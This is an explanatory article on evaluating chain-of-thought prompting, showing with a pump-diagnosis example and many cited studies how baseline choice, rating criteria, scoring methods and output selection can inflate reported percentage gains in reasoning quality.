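# Expert rating of chain-of-thought outputs: how rating protocols and percentage gains can overstate improvements in reasoning quality

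## What experts rate and what a percentage gain claims

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a language model to write out its reasoning steps before it gives an answer. Researchers usually measure the benefit against standard prompting, in which the model gets the same task without that request. For arithmetic or multiple-choice questions, they can count the right answers under each prompt. Many professional tasks have no list of right answers, so researchers ask experts in the field to score the model's written analyses, and then report the percentage by which the scores rose.

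Suppose a pump at a waterworks rattles as though gravel were passing through it. Its output has fallen, and its inlet pressure is lower than it was last week. An engineer asks a model for the cause. Under standard prompting, the model might reply in one line that the pump is cavitating and the inlet strainer should be checked for a blockage. Under chain-of-thought prompting, it might explain that low inlet pressure lets some of the water turn to vapour bubbles inside the pump, which is called cavitation. The bubbles cause the rattle by collapsing against the spinning impeller, and they reduce output by taking up space that water would have filled. The model might add that a worn bearing would also make a noise but would not lower the inlet pressure, so the most likely explanation is cavitation due to a blocked strainer.

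Both replies give the same diagnosis. An engineer who scored them for logic and completeness would almost certainly prefer the longer one, and would be right to, because it gives reasons that a colleague can check. It is harder to tell whether the model reasoned any better when it wrote the longer reply.

The two conditions, standard and chain-of-thought prompting, have changed since researchers first defined them. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began each prompt with a few solved questions. For standard prompting, these examples gave only questions and answers, and for chain-of-thought prompting they also showed the working. One test question concerned a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 under standard prompting and 9, correctly, when it wrote out the steps. A few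 months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) improved results without worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Many models now write out reasoning without being asked, so the baseline is often the condition that needs a special instruction. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) had to ask for the final answer "without any working". The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. "Standard prompting" can therefore mean quite different requests, and readers have to look up which one a study used.

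### How a rating study works

Opening the strainer would settle the pump question, but not whether to repair or replace the pump. Several answers to that second question are defensible, and their quality lies in the reasons. Researchers turn to experts for tasks like that, and also because other people would miss some errors. *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error. A couple who both carried a harmful gene variant needed genetic testing of their embryos. Under two of the three prompts in the study, the model wrote that ordinary in vitro fertilisation would do, because the man's semen was normal. But this kind of testing requires injecting a single sperm into each egg, since stray DNA could otherwise contaminate the result. A fertility specialist knows this, while to others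 the model's reason sounds sensible.

The same team also had a language model, GPT-4o, score the outputs using the clinicians' criteria. Its averages for all three prompts were between 3.96 and 4.00 out of 5, whereas the clinicians' averages separated the best prompt from the others. This disagreement does not prove the clinicians right, but GPT-4o's scores are too similar to help anyone choose a prompt.

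The study's design is otherwise fairly typical. The researchers gave one model 200 patient records from an infertility clinic, each under three prompts: instructions alone, instructions with five randomly chosen examples, and instructions with six examples that physicians had selected for variety and depth. Two physicians, each with more than ten years in the field, scored all 600 outputs. They had first practised together on ten cases to settle what the criteria meant. The researchers blinded them to which prompt had produced each output and shuffled the order separately for each rater. The physicians scored every output from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) on each of three criteria, and the researchers averaged the scores for each prompt. The mean score for logic was 4.18 with instructions alone and 4.56 with the selected examples.

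The criteria vary in name from study to study, but three recur:

- **Logical structure**: each conclusion follows from what came before, in an order that a reader can follow.
- **Completeness**: the analysis deals with all the information and alternatives that matter. A pump diagnosis that ignored the falling inlet pressure would lose points here.
- **Technical accuracy**: the statements are true by the standards of the field. A reply that blamed the bubbles on high inlet pressure would fail, however tidy its argument.

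Liu and colleagues use longer labels, such as "logical coherence and clarity", for similar qualities. *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study on physiotherapy for low-back pain, includes ratings of reasoning, completeness and correctness, among other qualities. In *Comprehensive evaluation of large language models for pediatric pectus excavatum education*, which concerns a chest wall deformity, experts scored accuracy, completeness and relevance on a six-point scale.

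All three prompts in the fertility study led the model to write a chain of reasoning, so the difference between 4.18 and 4.56 is between two ways of asking for one. *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with a direct prompt. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a photograph and a short history for each of 300 mouth lesions. Two blinded pathologists scored the resulting lists of possible diagnoses on five criteria, for a total of up to 10. Chain-of-thought outputs averaged 8.49, 0.88 points above those from the direct prompt. The model's first choice matched the biopsy in 55% of cases with chain-of-thought and 49% with the direct prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain.

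The study's chain-of-thought prompt told the model to reason silently and show only the diagnoses with their probabilities. The pathologists therefore saw no reasoning steps, but the researchers present the higher score as better explanation quality. The reported counts are also odd. The two prompts differed on only six cases, four favouring one prompt and two favouring the other. A net difference of two cases is 6 percentage points in a sample of about 33, but less than 1 point in a sample of 300.

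### Four things that "better reasoning" can mean

The pathologists' scores rose, but that is not enough to conclude that they had found better reasoning. "Better reasoning" can mean more accurate answers, sounder steps, clearer presentation or a more faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Raters can judge some of these much better than others.

Correctness is the simplest quality to define, because the strainer is either blocked or not. But raters can verify correctness only if they know the truth or someone supplies it, for example from biopsies of the mouth lesions. Without such a check, an expert's correctness score is an informed opinion, though it may be a very good one.

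Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, consider reasoning steps valid if each is correct under the rules of its field and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. An expert in the field who takes the time can judge this from the written steps. Nwadike and colleagues still prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, wherever the task allows them. Otherwise, they accept scoring by rubric (a written list of criteria) as weaker evidence.

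Valid reasoning and correct answers often go together, though neither guarantees the other. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a right answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. They also read 50 that ended in a wrong answer, and in 46% of those the reasoning was almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error. Validity and correctness diverge more on harder material. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites olympiad-level mathematics problems on which the rate of invalid chains with correct answers reached 51.8%.

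Raters can see clear presentation most easily because it takes no checking. Numbered steps and a plainly stated conclusion help readers, and an engineer dealing with a rattling pump may value them a good deal. But an editor could add them to a poor analysis without changing its ideas. Rating criteria sometimes combine presentation with validity. The first criterion in the fertility study covered both consistent logic and clear expression, so the rise from 4.18 to 4.56 doesn't show how much either one improved.

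The last meaning, faithfulness, is whether a chain reports the considerations that actually led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human raters cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. On this view, human ratings measure plausibility.

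In the fertility study, the researchers gave the model the physicians' diagnosis and treatment plan along with each record and asked it to write the reasoning that connected them. They wanted material for training other models. The clinicians could judge whether the reasoning was sound, but it could not have been a record of how the model arrived at the plan, because the plan came from the physicians.

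Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They took chains that two models had written for school-level mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate the later sentence. They counted the deleted sentence as influential if the later sentence's meaning changed. For 50 questions each, 80 people with university degrees tried to pick the influential sentence out of four. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

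One of the questions concerned a runner who does 60-metre sprints. A later sentence stated the length of a sprint, and the earlier sentence that mattered to it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the more obvious candidate, which gave the same length. Deleting a sentence is a somewhat crude test, because the length was also in the original problem, where the model could still find it. The participants were not expert raters, but the mathematics was easy, and neither education nor experience with AI made a difference to their scores. Knowing more about pumps would probably not help an engineer with the same task.

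Researchers can test faithfulness indirectly. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that different tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. All of these tests are experiments on the model. A panel that reads only the finished text can judge the written analysis, and can check the diagnosis if somebody opens the strainer, but it cannot establish whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

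### From scores to a percentage

Suppose that the panel's mean score is 3.0 under standard prompting and 3.6 under chain-of-thought prompting. The absolute gain is the new mean minus the baseline mean:

3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 points.

The relative gain is the absolute gain divided by the baseline mean:

0.6 / 3.0 = 0.20, or 20%.

The same gain can leave a different impression when it is given as a percentage instead of in points. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared short, vague prompts with versions rewritten from a checklist, on tasks such as planning a holiday and writing code. The mean score rose from 5.67 to 7.50 out of 8, a gain of 1.83 points, or about 32%. The people who ran the prompts also judged the outputs, which is a separate reason to treat the figure with some caution. In the fertility study, the rise of 0.38 points on logic is about 9%. *Strengthening Human-Centric Chain-of-Thought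 Reasoning Integrity in LLMs* (Zhou, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 45.7% in a study of network attacks.

A relative gain of 20% does not mean that 20% more of the analyses were right, or that every analysis improved by a fifth. It means that an average of raters' scores went up by a fifth of its starting value. To get from there to a sentence such as "experts found the reasoning 40% better", a reader has to accept quite a lot:

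1. The baseline was fair. The standard prompt gave the model the same information and a reasonable request, and the outputs that the experts saw were typical of each prompt.
2. The criteria measured the quality of the analysis. If the new prompt orders the model to number its steps, and raters award points for numbered steps, the gain may show only that the model followed the order.
3. The raters did not know which prompt had produced which output, and could not work it out from the text.
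4. Length, polish and general impression did not push the scores up on their own.
5. The raters agreed closely enough that another group of experts would have found roughly the same gain.
6. Where anyone could check, the analyses with higher scores were also right more often.
7. The 40% summarises all the outputs, with a stated margin of uncertainty. It is not the best result among many models and criteria, and it does not owe its size to a very low starting score.

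## Choosing the baseline and the outputs to be rated

The same chain-of-thought outputs can show a large gain or almost none, depending on what the model had to do under standard prompting. Researchers use three main forms of it:

| Standard prompting | What the model receives | What the gain over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | The question alone | What a request for steps adds to the model's usual behaviour |
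| Requested answer | The question and a request for the answer alone | The effect of asking for steps instead of asking for none, whether or not the model complies |
| Forced answer | The question and the opening of a reply, which the researchers cut off after a few words | The effect of having written steps at all, mixed with any disruption from the forced opening |

A current model would probably explain cavitation even if it were given the pump question with no instruction. If asked for only the cause, it might reply "blocked strainer", or it might still explain. To force an answer without an explanation, researchers would begin the model's reply with "The cause is" and stop it a few words later.

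Ariel and colleagues found that only four of 20 published comparisons constrained the direct answer. In the other 16, the model could write out its reasoning even in the baseline condition.

### How much the baseline matters

To measure the effect of this choice, they tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and logic and language puzzles. The models answered the same questions in three conditions. In the first, the prompt included "Let's think step by step". In the second, it asked for only the final answer. In the third, the forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of an answer box into the reply and allowed at most 16 more tokens (word pieces). They repeated everything under 24 prompt templates because small changes in wording and format can change accuracy.

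Many models reasoned when told not to. Under that instruction, an average of 43% of answers on each mathematics set and 32% on the puzzles ran past 16 tokens. Some models almost never wrote a long answer to the school problems, and others always did. To check which answers contained reasoning, the researchers had another language model read a sample. It found a step of reasoning in 63% of the long answers on school mathematics, 68% on competition mathematics and 44% on the puzzles, but in at most 1% of the short ones. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models answered at length a third of the time.

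These long answers had much of the benefit that the baseline was supposed to exclude. On competition mathematics, they were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% when the models were forced to answer the same questions at once and 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting.

The effect was large for the most accurate model in the study, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems, chain-of-thought prompting gained it 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers and 16.0 over its forced ones. The chain-of-thought accuracy is the same in both sums, so the whole difference comes from the baseline. Qwen4-Max had written long requested answers to 79% of the problems. If those answers were as good as chain-of-thought answers, and the short ones only as good as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be the forced gain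 times the share of short answers:

0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points.

That is close to the 2.7 points that the researchers observed.

Models differ in how often they reason unasked, so the baseline also affects which of them seems to benefit most. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of every pair of models and found that switching the baseline from requested to forced answers reversed which model gained more in 20% of pairs on school mathematics, 21% on competition mathematics and 18% on the puzzles. Among six larger models, with up to 675 billion parameters, the order reversed in 9 of 45 comparisons. A claim that one model gains more than another from chain-of-thought prompting may therefore only mean that it is better at answering without reasoning when asked to.

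Forcing an answer can also affect the baseline score. One model in the panel wrote hardly any working when asked for the answer alone, and got 36.2% of the competition problems right. It got 50.7% right when the researchers began its reply for it, so the opening itself had changed its answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) began replies in a similar way but let the models continue. Some models then reasoned after the answer, or inside the box meant for it. On open-ended mathematics, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 83.8% to 32.8%.

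Lei and colleagues also found that models told to answer directly, without any reasoning, still reasoned explicitly in 0.1% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 5% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 62% of replies to open-ended ones. The open-ended questions were all mathematics, which might explain part of the contrast. But when the team put the same numerical questions to one model in all three forms, with its thinking mode off and no instruction against reasoning, the model reasoned in 37% of replies to the yes-or-no version, 87% to the multiple-choice version and 90% to the open-ended version. Experts nearly always rate open-ended analyses, so researchers who ask for "just the answer" in a rating study should expect a good deal of reasoning anyway.

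### What the request still adds

In the Wharton business school report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much chain-of-thought prompting still helps. They gave eight models 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, repeating each question 25 times per condition. For the baseline, they asked the models to "answer directly without any explanation or thinking".

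With chain-of-thought prompting, average accuracy among models without built-in reasoning rose most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7%). GPT-4o-mini gained 4.4%, which chance could explain. Chain-of-thought requests to these models took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35% to 600%. Reasoning models benefited much less. Accuracy rose 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, and fell 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their requests took 10 to 20 seconds longer, an increase of 20% to 80%.

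A reasoning model works through the question before it replies, even if the prompt asks for a direct answer, so its baseline already includes most of the benefit of reasoning. The 3% gain that Meincke and colleagues found for such models is therefore only what the request to reason adds. They also tried the questions with no instruction at all, and in most cases the models still wrote a short chain of reasoning.

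The models in the Wharton tests are old now, but the result still helps in judging newer claims. Current flagship models reason by default, so if a study reports that asking one to think step by step improved its reasoning by 40%, the baseline is the obvious place to look for an explanation.

### Rating steps that the baseline never showed

An accuracy test scores only the answer in both conditions, but expert raters score the whole text, and a bare answer gives them very little to score. Suppose three engineers rate the pump diagnosis from 1 to 5 on logical structure, completeness and technical accuracy. The one-line reply gets 1 for structure, because it has no steps, 2 for completeness and 5 for accuracy. The long reply gets 4, 4 and 5. Its average is 62.5% higher (4.33 compared with 2.67), although both replies name the same fault.

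The engineers applied the criterion correctly, since it covers what is written and a bare answer shows no logical structure. But the low score reflects the researchers' instruction to the model to leave out its reasons. If the researchers had asked the baseline for reasons too, its scores might have been 4, 3 and 5, for an average of 4.0 and a gain of about 8%.

In *An Analysis of Architectural Impact on LLM-based Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Urgun and Arı (2025) gave four models 1,200 puzzles, each a grid of shapes with a missing panel to work out. They report accuracy and a score from 0 to 10 for the written reasoning, where 0 means the output shows none. With one attempt per puzzle, GPT-4.1 Mini was the most accurate, at 46.9%, but averaged only 3.14 for reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 8.31 and solved 32.6%. Urgun and Arı suggest that GPT-4.1 Mini succeeded more by matching patterns than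 by structured reasoning. They may be right, but a model that reasoned well and wrote little of it down would also get a low score.

The percentage gain also depends on how often a model gives reasons when told to give only the answer. Suppose that raters give 2 to any bare answer and 4 to any reply with reasons, whichever prompt produced it, and that two models always give reasons when asked. If the first model gives only bare answers in the baseline, its baseline score is 2 and its gain is 100%. If the second gives reasons in 40% of its baseline replies, its baseline score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 and its gain is 43%, even though the two models' explanations could be equally good.

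There are three usual remedies, and none of them is complete by itself.

Asking for an explanation in both conditions gives the raters reasons to judge in each. But a baseline model that explains before it answers is doing chain-of-thought reasoning, and if it answers first, the explanation comes too late to help it reach the answer. Wei and colleagues tried this second order in 2022, using worked examples that gave the reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as under standard prompting.

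An explanation written after an answer is also a different kind of text from reasoning written before it. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question on the same passage. Explanations written after the answer improved these predictions by 2.8 to 4.5 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before it improved them by 18.4 to 24.0 points. Some of this advantage probably came from information about the passage, since one model's reasoning also helped to predict the other models' answers. These results don't measure quality, and an expert might still prefer the later explanation. But a study that compares the two is comparing different kinds of text as well as the reasoning behind them.

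**Raters can be shown only the final report**, in a fixed format, regardless of how the model reasoned to produce it. Hassanein and colleagues came close to this in their study of mouth lesions, where both prompts asked for only the three most likely diagnoses and their probabilities. The chain-of-thought outputs still averaged 152 tokens, against 72 for the direct prompt. Asking for the same format evidently does not guarantee it, so researchers have to check the outputs. Ratings of a final report also cannot support a claim about the reasoning steps.

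Raters may favour longer texts even when they don't know which prompt produced them, so some studies set a length limit. *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, for instance, gave three chatbots the same instruction to answer patients' questions in no more than 150 words. Lengths can still differ under such a limit, since one prompt may produce 60 words where another produces 150. If the limit applies to the working as well as the report, it may also cut short the reasoning that the study is meant to test.

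The remedies work better together. For the pump, both prompts could ask for a report of 120 to 150 words that names the fault and then gives the reasons. The chain-of-thought prompt would also ask the model to work through the problem first in a separate passage, which the researchers would remove before the engineers saw the reports. Any gain would then suggest that the working led to a better report. If the model reasons by default, it would reason before writing either report, so the gain would show only the effect of the extra instruction.

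Sometimes the user wants to see the steps. An engineer who must justify a shutdown to a manager is better off with the long reply than the one-line reply, and comparing the two as they stand is fair. The finding is then that the prompt produced a fuller explanation, which is a more modest claim than saying it improved the model's reasoning.

### Choosing tasks and outputs

The choice of tasks can determine how large a gain the raters find. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined the results of more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. On a broad test of general knowledge, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. A panel could therefore find a large gain when rating flow calculations but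 almost none when rating maintenance advice.

Researchers should fix the tasks before they see any outputs and say how they chose them. The systematic review *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that 37 of the studies it covered (27%) did not describe where their prompts came from. By contrast, *Generative AI chatbots as sources of phimosis-related consumer health information* states that its results depend on 15 queries the researchers selected from Google Trends.

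A sample may not have been selected by the rule a paper states. Hassanein and colleagues describe their patients as consecutive, which would rule out picking convenient cases. But after exclusions they had exactly 60 lesions in each of five diagnostic categories, and consecutive patients would be unlikely to produce such an even split.

A model can produce a different output each time it runs the same task. Meincke and colleagues found that this variation matters even when answers are only marked right or wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting generally raised average accuracy in the models without built-in reasoning, but the share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%. A study that asked each question once would have missed this drop. Many rating studies collect a single response per question, including the emergency-medicine study with the 150-word limit.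 This is a reasonable way to see what a user gets on a first try, as long as the researchers don't present it as a measure of how the model usually performs. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* states that its design does not test how stable the responses are.

Experts cannot read 25 versions of every analysis, so researchers can generate several per task and randomly select two or three for rating. They should not pick the best ones, even if they use the same rule for both prompts. Suppose five outputs under standard prompting would all score 3, while five under chain-of-thought prompting would score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Both sets average 3. If the raters see only the best output from each set, they compare a 3 with a 4, and the researchers report a 33% gain that comes entirely from the greater spread. Urgun and Arı ran every configuration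 five times and kept the most accurate run. They acknowledge that this represents a best case, but readers need the average to know what to expect from an ordinary run.

### Giving both prompts the same effort

Researchers often spend weeks on a new prompt and compare it with the first baseline that came to mind. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong*, an expert panel first scored chatbot answers to 25 questions. The panel then studied the errors and designed a new prompt to address them, and the researchers compared one model's answers before and after within the same sample. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory. But because the panel designed the new prompt knowing where the old answers went wrong, the gain may be smaller on questions the panel has not seen.

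A fairer procedure is to tune both prompts on practice tasks, with the same number of attempts and the same people giving advice, and then compare them once on new tasks. The prompts should also contain the same material. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gave both conditions the same worked examples and removed only the reasoning from the baseline's copies. If the chain-of-thought prompt for the pump includes the maintenance history, or tells the model to act as a senior engineer, the standard prompt should do the same. Otherwise the gain may come from the history or the role rather than the reasoning steps.

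Even well-matched examples affect more than the reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues showed models five solved school problems with answers only, the models learned to be brief, and the share of requested answers that were long fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. In a rating study, experts would then have more bare answers to mark down, which would increase the gain.

Prompt wording also affects the results. In 13% of model pairs tested on school mathematics, changing only the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed which model gained more. It is worth trying a few versions of both prompts on the practice tasks and reporting how much the results change.

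Readers can check most of this only if the researchers publish the exact prompts and keep every output. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, covers how prompts are developed and how responses are archived. With the archived responses, a reader can count how many baseline outputs contain reasoning and compare their ratings with those of outputs that give only an answer.

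## Defining the criteria and the scoring method

If researchers ask for a score from 1 to 5 on "logical structure" without defining it, each rater has to decide what it means. One engineer may look for numbered steps and another for a diagnosis that follows from the pressure readings. Both could rate the same report carefully and still score it two points apart. It helps to turn each criterion into questions that a rater can answer by pointing at something in the text.

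### From criteria to questions

Lee and Hockenmaier, who surveyed the many terms in use for the quality of reasoning steps, sort them into four categories. The flawed steps below could all come from an analysis of the rattling pump:

- **Groundedness**: the step is true to the information in the question. "The crew cleaned the strainer last week" fails if nobody reported any cleaning.
- **Validity**: the step contains no error of inference or calculation. "Output has fallen, so the inlet valve must be partly closed" fails, because several other faults also reduce output.
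- **Coherence**: earlier steps supply what this one relies on. "Their collapse against the impeller makes the rattle" fails if nothing before it mentioned bubbles.
- **Utility**: the step helps to reach the correct answer. "The impeller is the part that spins" is true, but it brings the engineer no closer to the fault.

A single step can fail in more than one way. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that says Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question states that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, since 1879 + 76 = 1955.

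An incoherent step can still be valid. The sentence about the collapse is true, but it doesn't mention the bubbles. An engineer could infer them, but would have to stop reading to do so. How much a writer may leave out depends on the reader, which makes coherence the most subjective of the four criteria. In a set of science explanations cited in the survey, one team of annotators treated "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step and another team did not.

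The usual criteria in rating studies do not match these four categories one to one. Logical structure covers validity and coherence. Technical accuracy covers groundedness, and also general statements about pumps that are not in the question, which an engineer therefore has to check against the physics. Completeness concerns missing steps, so it has no counterpart among the categories, which apply only to steps that are written down.

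For the pump, the questions might look like this:

| Criterion | Questions for the rater |
|---|---|
| Logical structure | Does each conclusion follow from statements before it? Does the analysis rely on anything that it has not introduced? |
| Completeness | Does it account for the rattle, the lost output and the low inlet pressure? Does it rule out at least one other cause, with a reason? |
| Technical accuracy | Does every reading match what the waterworks reported? Is every statement about how pumps behave true? |

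None of these questions mentions headings, numbering or length, so a plain paragraph could earn full marks. Researchers who care about presentation can score it as a separate criterion. That avoids the problem in the fertility study, where one score covered both logic and clear expression.

Raters may still give similar scores on separate criteria. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to score chains of thought from nine small models on four criteria adapted from the survey. Scores for internal consistency, coherence and utility had rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Scores for sticking to the facts of the problem correlated less with the others, at 0.35 to 0.61. In a blind check, human annotators' scores were within one point of GPT-4o-mini's 78% of the time, but experts might separate the criteria better than either the model or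 the annotators.

If scores on three of the four criteria rise and fall together, a study that reports improvement on all three may be counting one improvement three times. An average over the four criteria would then give that one quality three-quarters of the weight. The scores might be correlated because of a halo effect, or because chains that are good in one respect really are good in the others. The correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

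### Four ways to score

With a holistic score, the rater reads the whole analysis and gives it a number from 1 to 5, either overall or for each criterion. This is quick, and the score can reflect qualities nobody thought to list, such as whether a colleague could act on the report. But the number doesn't record the rater's reasons, and two raters who both give a 3 may be objecting to different things. *Prosa* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, suggests how much personal standards can matter. Three language models judged the same 1,000 conversations. They agreed on the rank of only 7 of the 16 chatbots when they gave holistic scores, but on 14 when they answered yes-or-no questions. Human raters may differ more or less than these models did.

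Raters can also go through the analysis step by step and mark each error, or stop at the first one. This is the best way to find a bad inference in a fluent text, and it lets anyone who doubts the verdict check the marked step. It takes far longer, however, and requires a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the usual rules, such as one step per sentence, depend heavily on how a model formats its text. Under that rule, an argument with one error scores 90% if it is written in ten short sentences but 67% if it is written in three long ones. A model can therefore raise its score by adding harmless steps. This method also misses omissions, since a diagnosis that never mentions the inlet pressure may contain no faulty steps.

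A task-specific checklist helps raters catch omissions. Before seeing any outputs, an expert lists what a good answer must contain and how many points each item is worth. Scoring is then fairly quick, but the expert has to write a new list for every task, and other experts may disagree with the point values. Checklists work badly for answers that are correct in ways the expert did not foresee. A model can also earn points for mentioning an item without using it properly.

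The fourth method is to show the rater two outputs for the same task and ask which is better. Small differences are easier to see side by side. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged the look of images. They agreed somewhat more when they chose between two images than when they scored each on five levels, even after the researchers converted the scores into choices. Comparing two long analyses takes more effort than comparing two pictures, so the advantage may be smaller for reasoning.

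Comparing two prompts takes only one choice per task, but with eight conditions, comparing every pair of outputs takes 28. A choice also doesn't show how good either output is. *ResearchQA* (2025) let experts answer "both bad" as well as left, right or tie. That option is worth copying, because without it a win between two wrong diagnoses counts the same as a win between two good ones. Wins also can't be converted into a percentage gain, because a prompt that makes every analysis very slightly better could win every comparison.

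### One faulty analysis, scored four ways

Suppose that the strainer is in fact blocked, and that chain-of-thought prompting produces this analysis:

1. The inlet pressure is lower than it was last week.
2. At low pressure, some of the water turns to vapour bubbles inside the pump.
3. The bubbles collapse against the impeller, which makes the rattle.
4. They also take up space, so the output falls.
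5. The crew cleaned the strainer last week, so it is not blocked.
6. The inlet valve must therefore be partly closed.

Under standard prompting, the model gives the same one-line reply as before: the pump is cavitating, so check the inlet strainer.

The first four steps of the analysis are right. Step 5 is ungrounded because nobody reported any cleaning. Step 6 would be invalid even if the strainer were clean, since a low water level in the supply tank could also reduce the inlet pressure.

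An engineer who gives holistic scores might be impressed by the explanation and give the analysis 4 and the one-line reply 2. An engineer who marks steps would find four of the analysis's six steps sound, and both statements in the one-line reply. The checklist might award 2 points for naming cavitation, 2 for linking it to the low inlet pressure, 1 for explaining the rattle and the lost output, 3 for sending the crew to the strainer, and 2 for correctly ruling out another cause. Each reply would get 5 of the 10 points. An engineer who must choose which reply to give the repair crew would pick the one-line reply, because the analysis sends them to the wrong part.

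| Method | Faulty analysis | One-line reply | Apparent effect of chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic score | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% better |
| Step marking | 4 of 6 steps sound | 2 of 2 statements sound | 33% worse |
| Checklist | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | No difference |
| Choice between two | Loses | Wins | Worse |

The engineers answered different questions, and none of them made a mistake. The wording of each question also matters. If the last engineer had been asked which reply explains the symptoms better, they would have chosen the analysis. Researchers who scored the outputs in all four ways and published only the first result could truthfully write that the prompt doubled the experts' scores. They should therefore choose the method before they see the scores, and report any other methods they tried.

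Disagreements of this kind do not always average out over many outputs. *Before the Action* (2026) ranked models on the hypotheses they proposed, using both choices and scores from 1 to 5, apparently from automated judges. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, ranged from 0.52 to 0.82 depending on the subject. Ignoring ties, the two methods put 9% to 24% of model pairs in opposite orders.

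### How experts grade proofs

Graders of mathematical proofs use the strictest versions of these methods, because a single bad step can leave the whole conclusion unproved. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs written by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, or had reached the final stages of selection for it. They saw each proof without the model's name, marked it correct or incorrect, and wrote a short justification. They could abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs.

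The judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect, so they needed a rule for small faults. Under their instructions, a proof was correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points for an IMO problem. An arithmetic slip that was easy to fix did not make a proof incorrect, nor did omitting a special case that was easy to prove. Calling a step trivial when it was not obvious made a proof incorrect, as did extending a pattern from a few cases without proof. Four experienced judges tested the rules on about 300 proofs, and the team then rewrote the ambiguous parts.

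Clearer rules could not remove every disagreement. Two judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Some errors are easy to overlook. For example, one proof by DeepSeek-R1 showed that a sum was at least 3 − S/3 and that S was at least 3, then concluded that the sum was at least 3 − 1 = 2. This does not follow, because a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so 2 is the highest value the lower bound can take. A rater who reads for general impression would probably miss the error because the calculation is tidy and the result plausible.

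Partway through, the team began showing judges a summary of each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, with a list of possible problems. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. The summaries could also have swayed them, so the team checked whether human verdicts had moved closer to o4-mini's after the summaries were introduced. The team found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had introduced no bias. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since a small shift could have gone undetected and the proofs judged before and after the change were different. A better test would give the same proofs to some judges with summaries and to others without. The team left the summaries out of the experiments in which o4-mini also selected the proofs.

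Grading the steps revealed differences that couldn't be seen from the final answers alone. On problems with a numerical answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate. When Dekoninck and colleagues also required a correct proof, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

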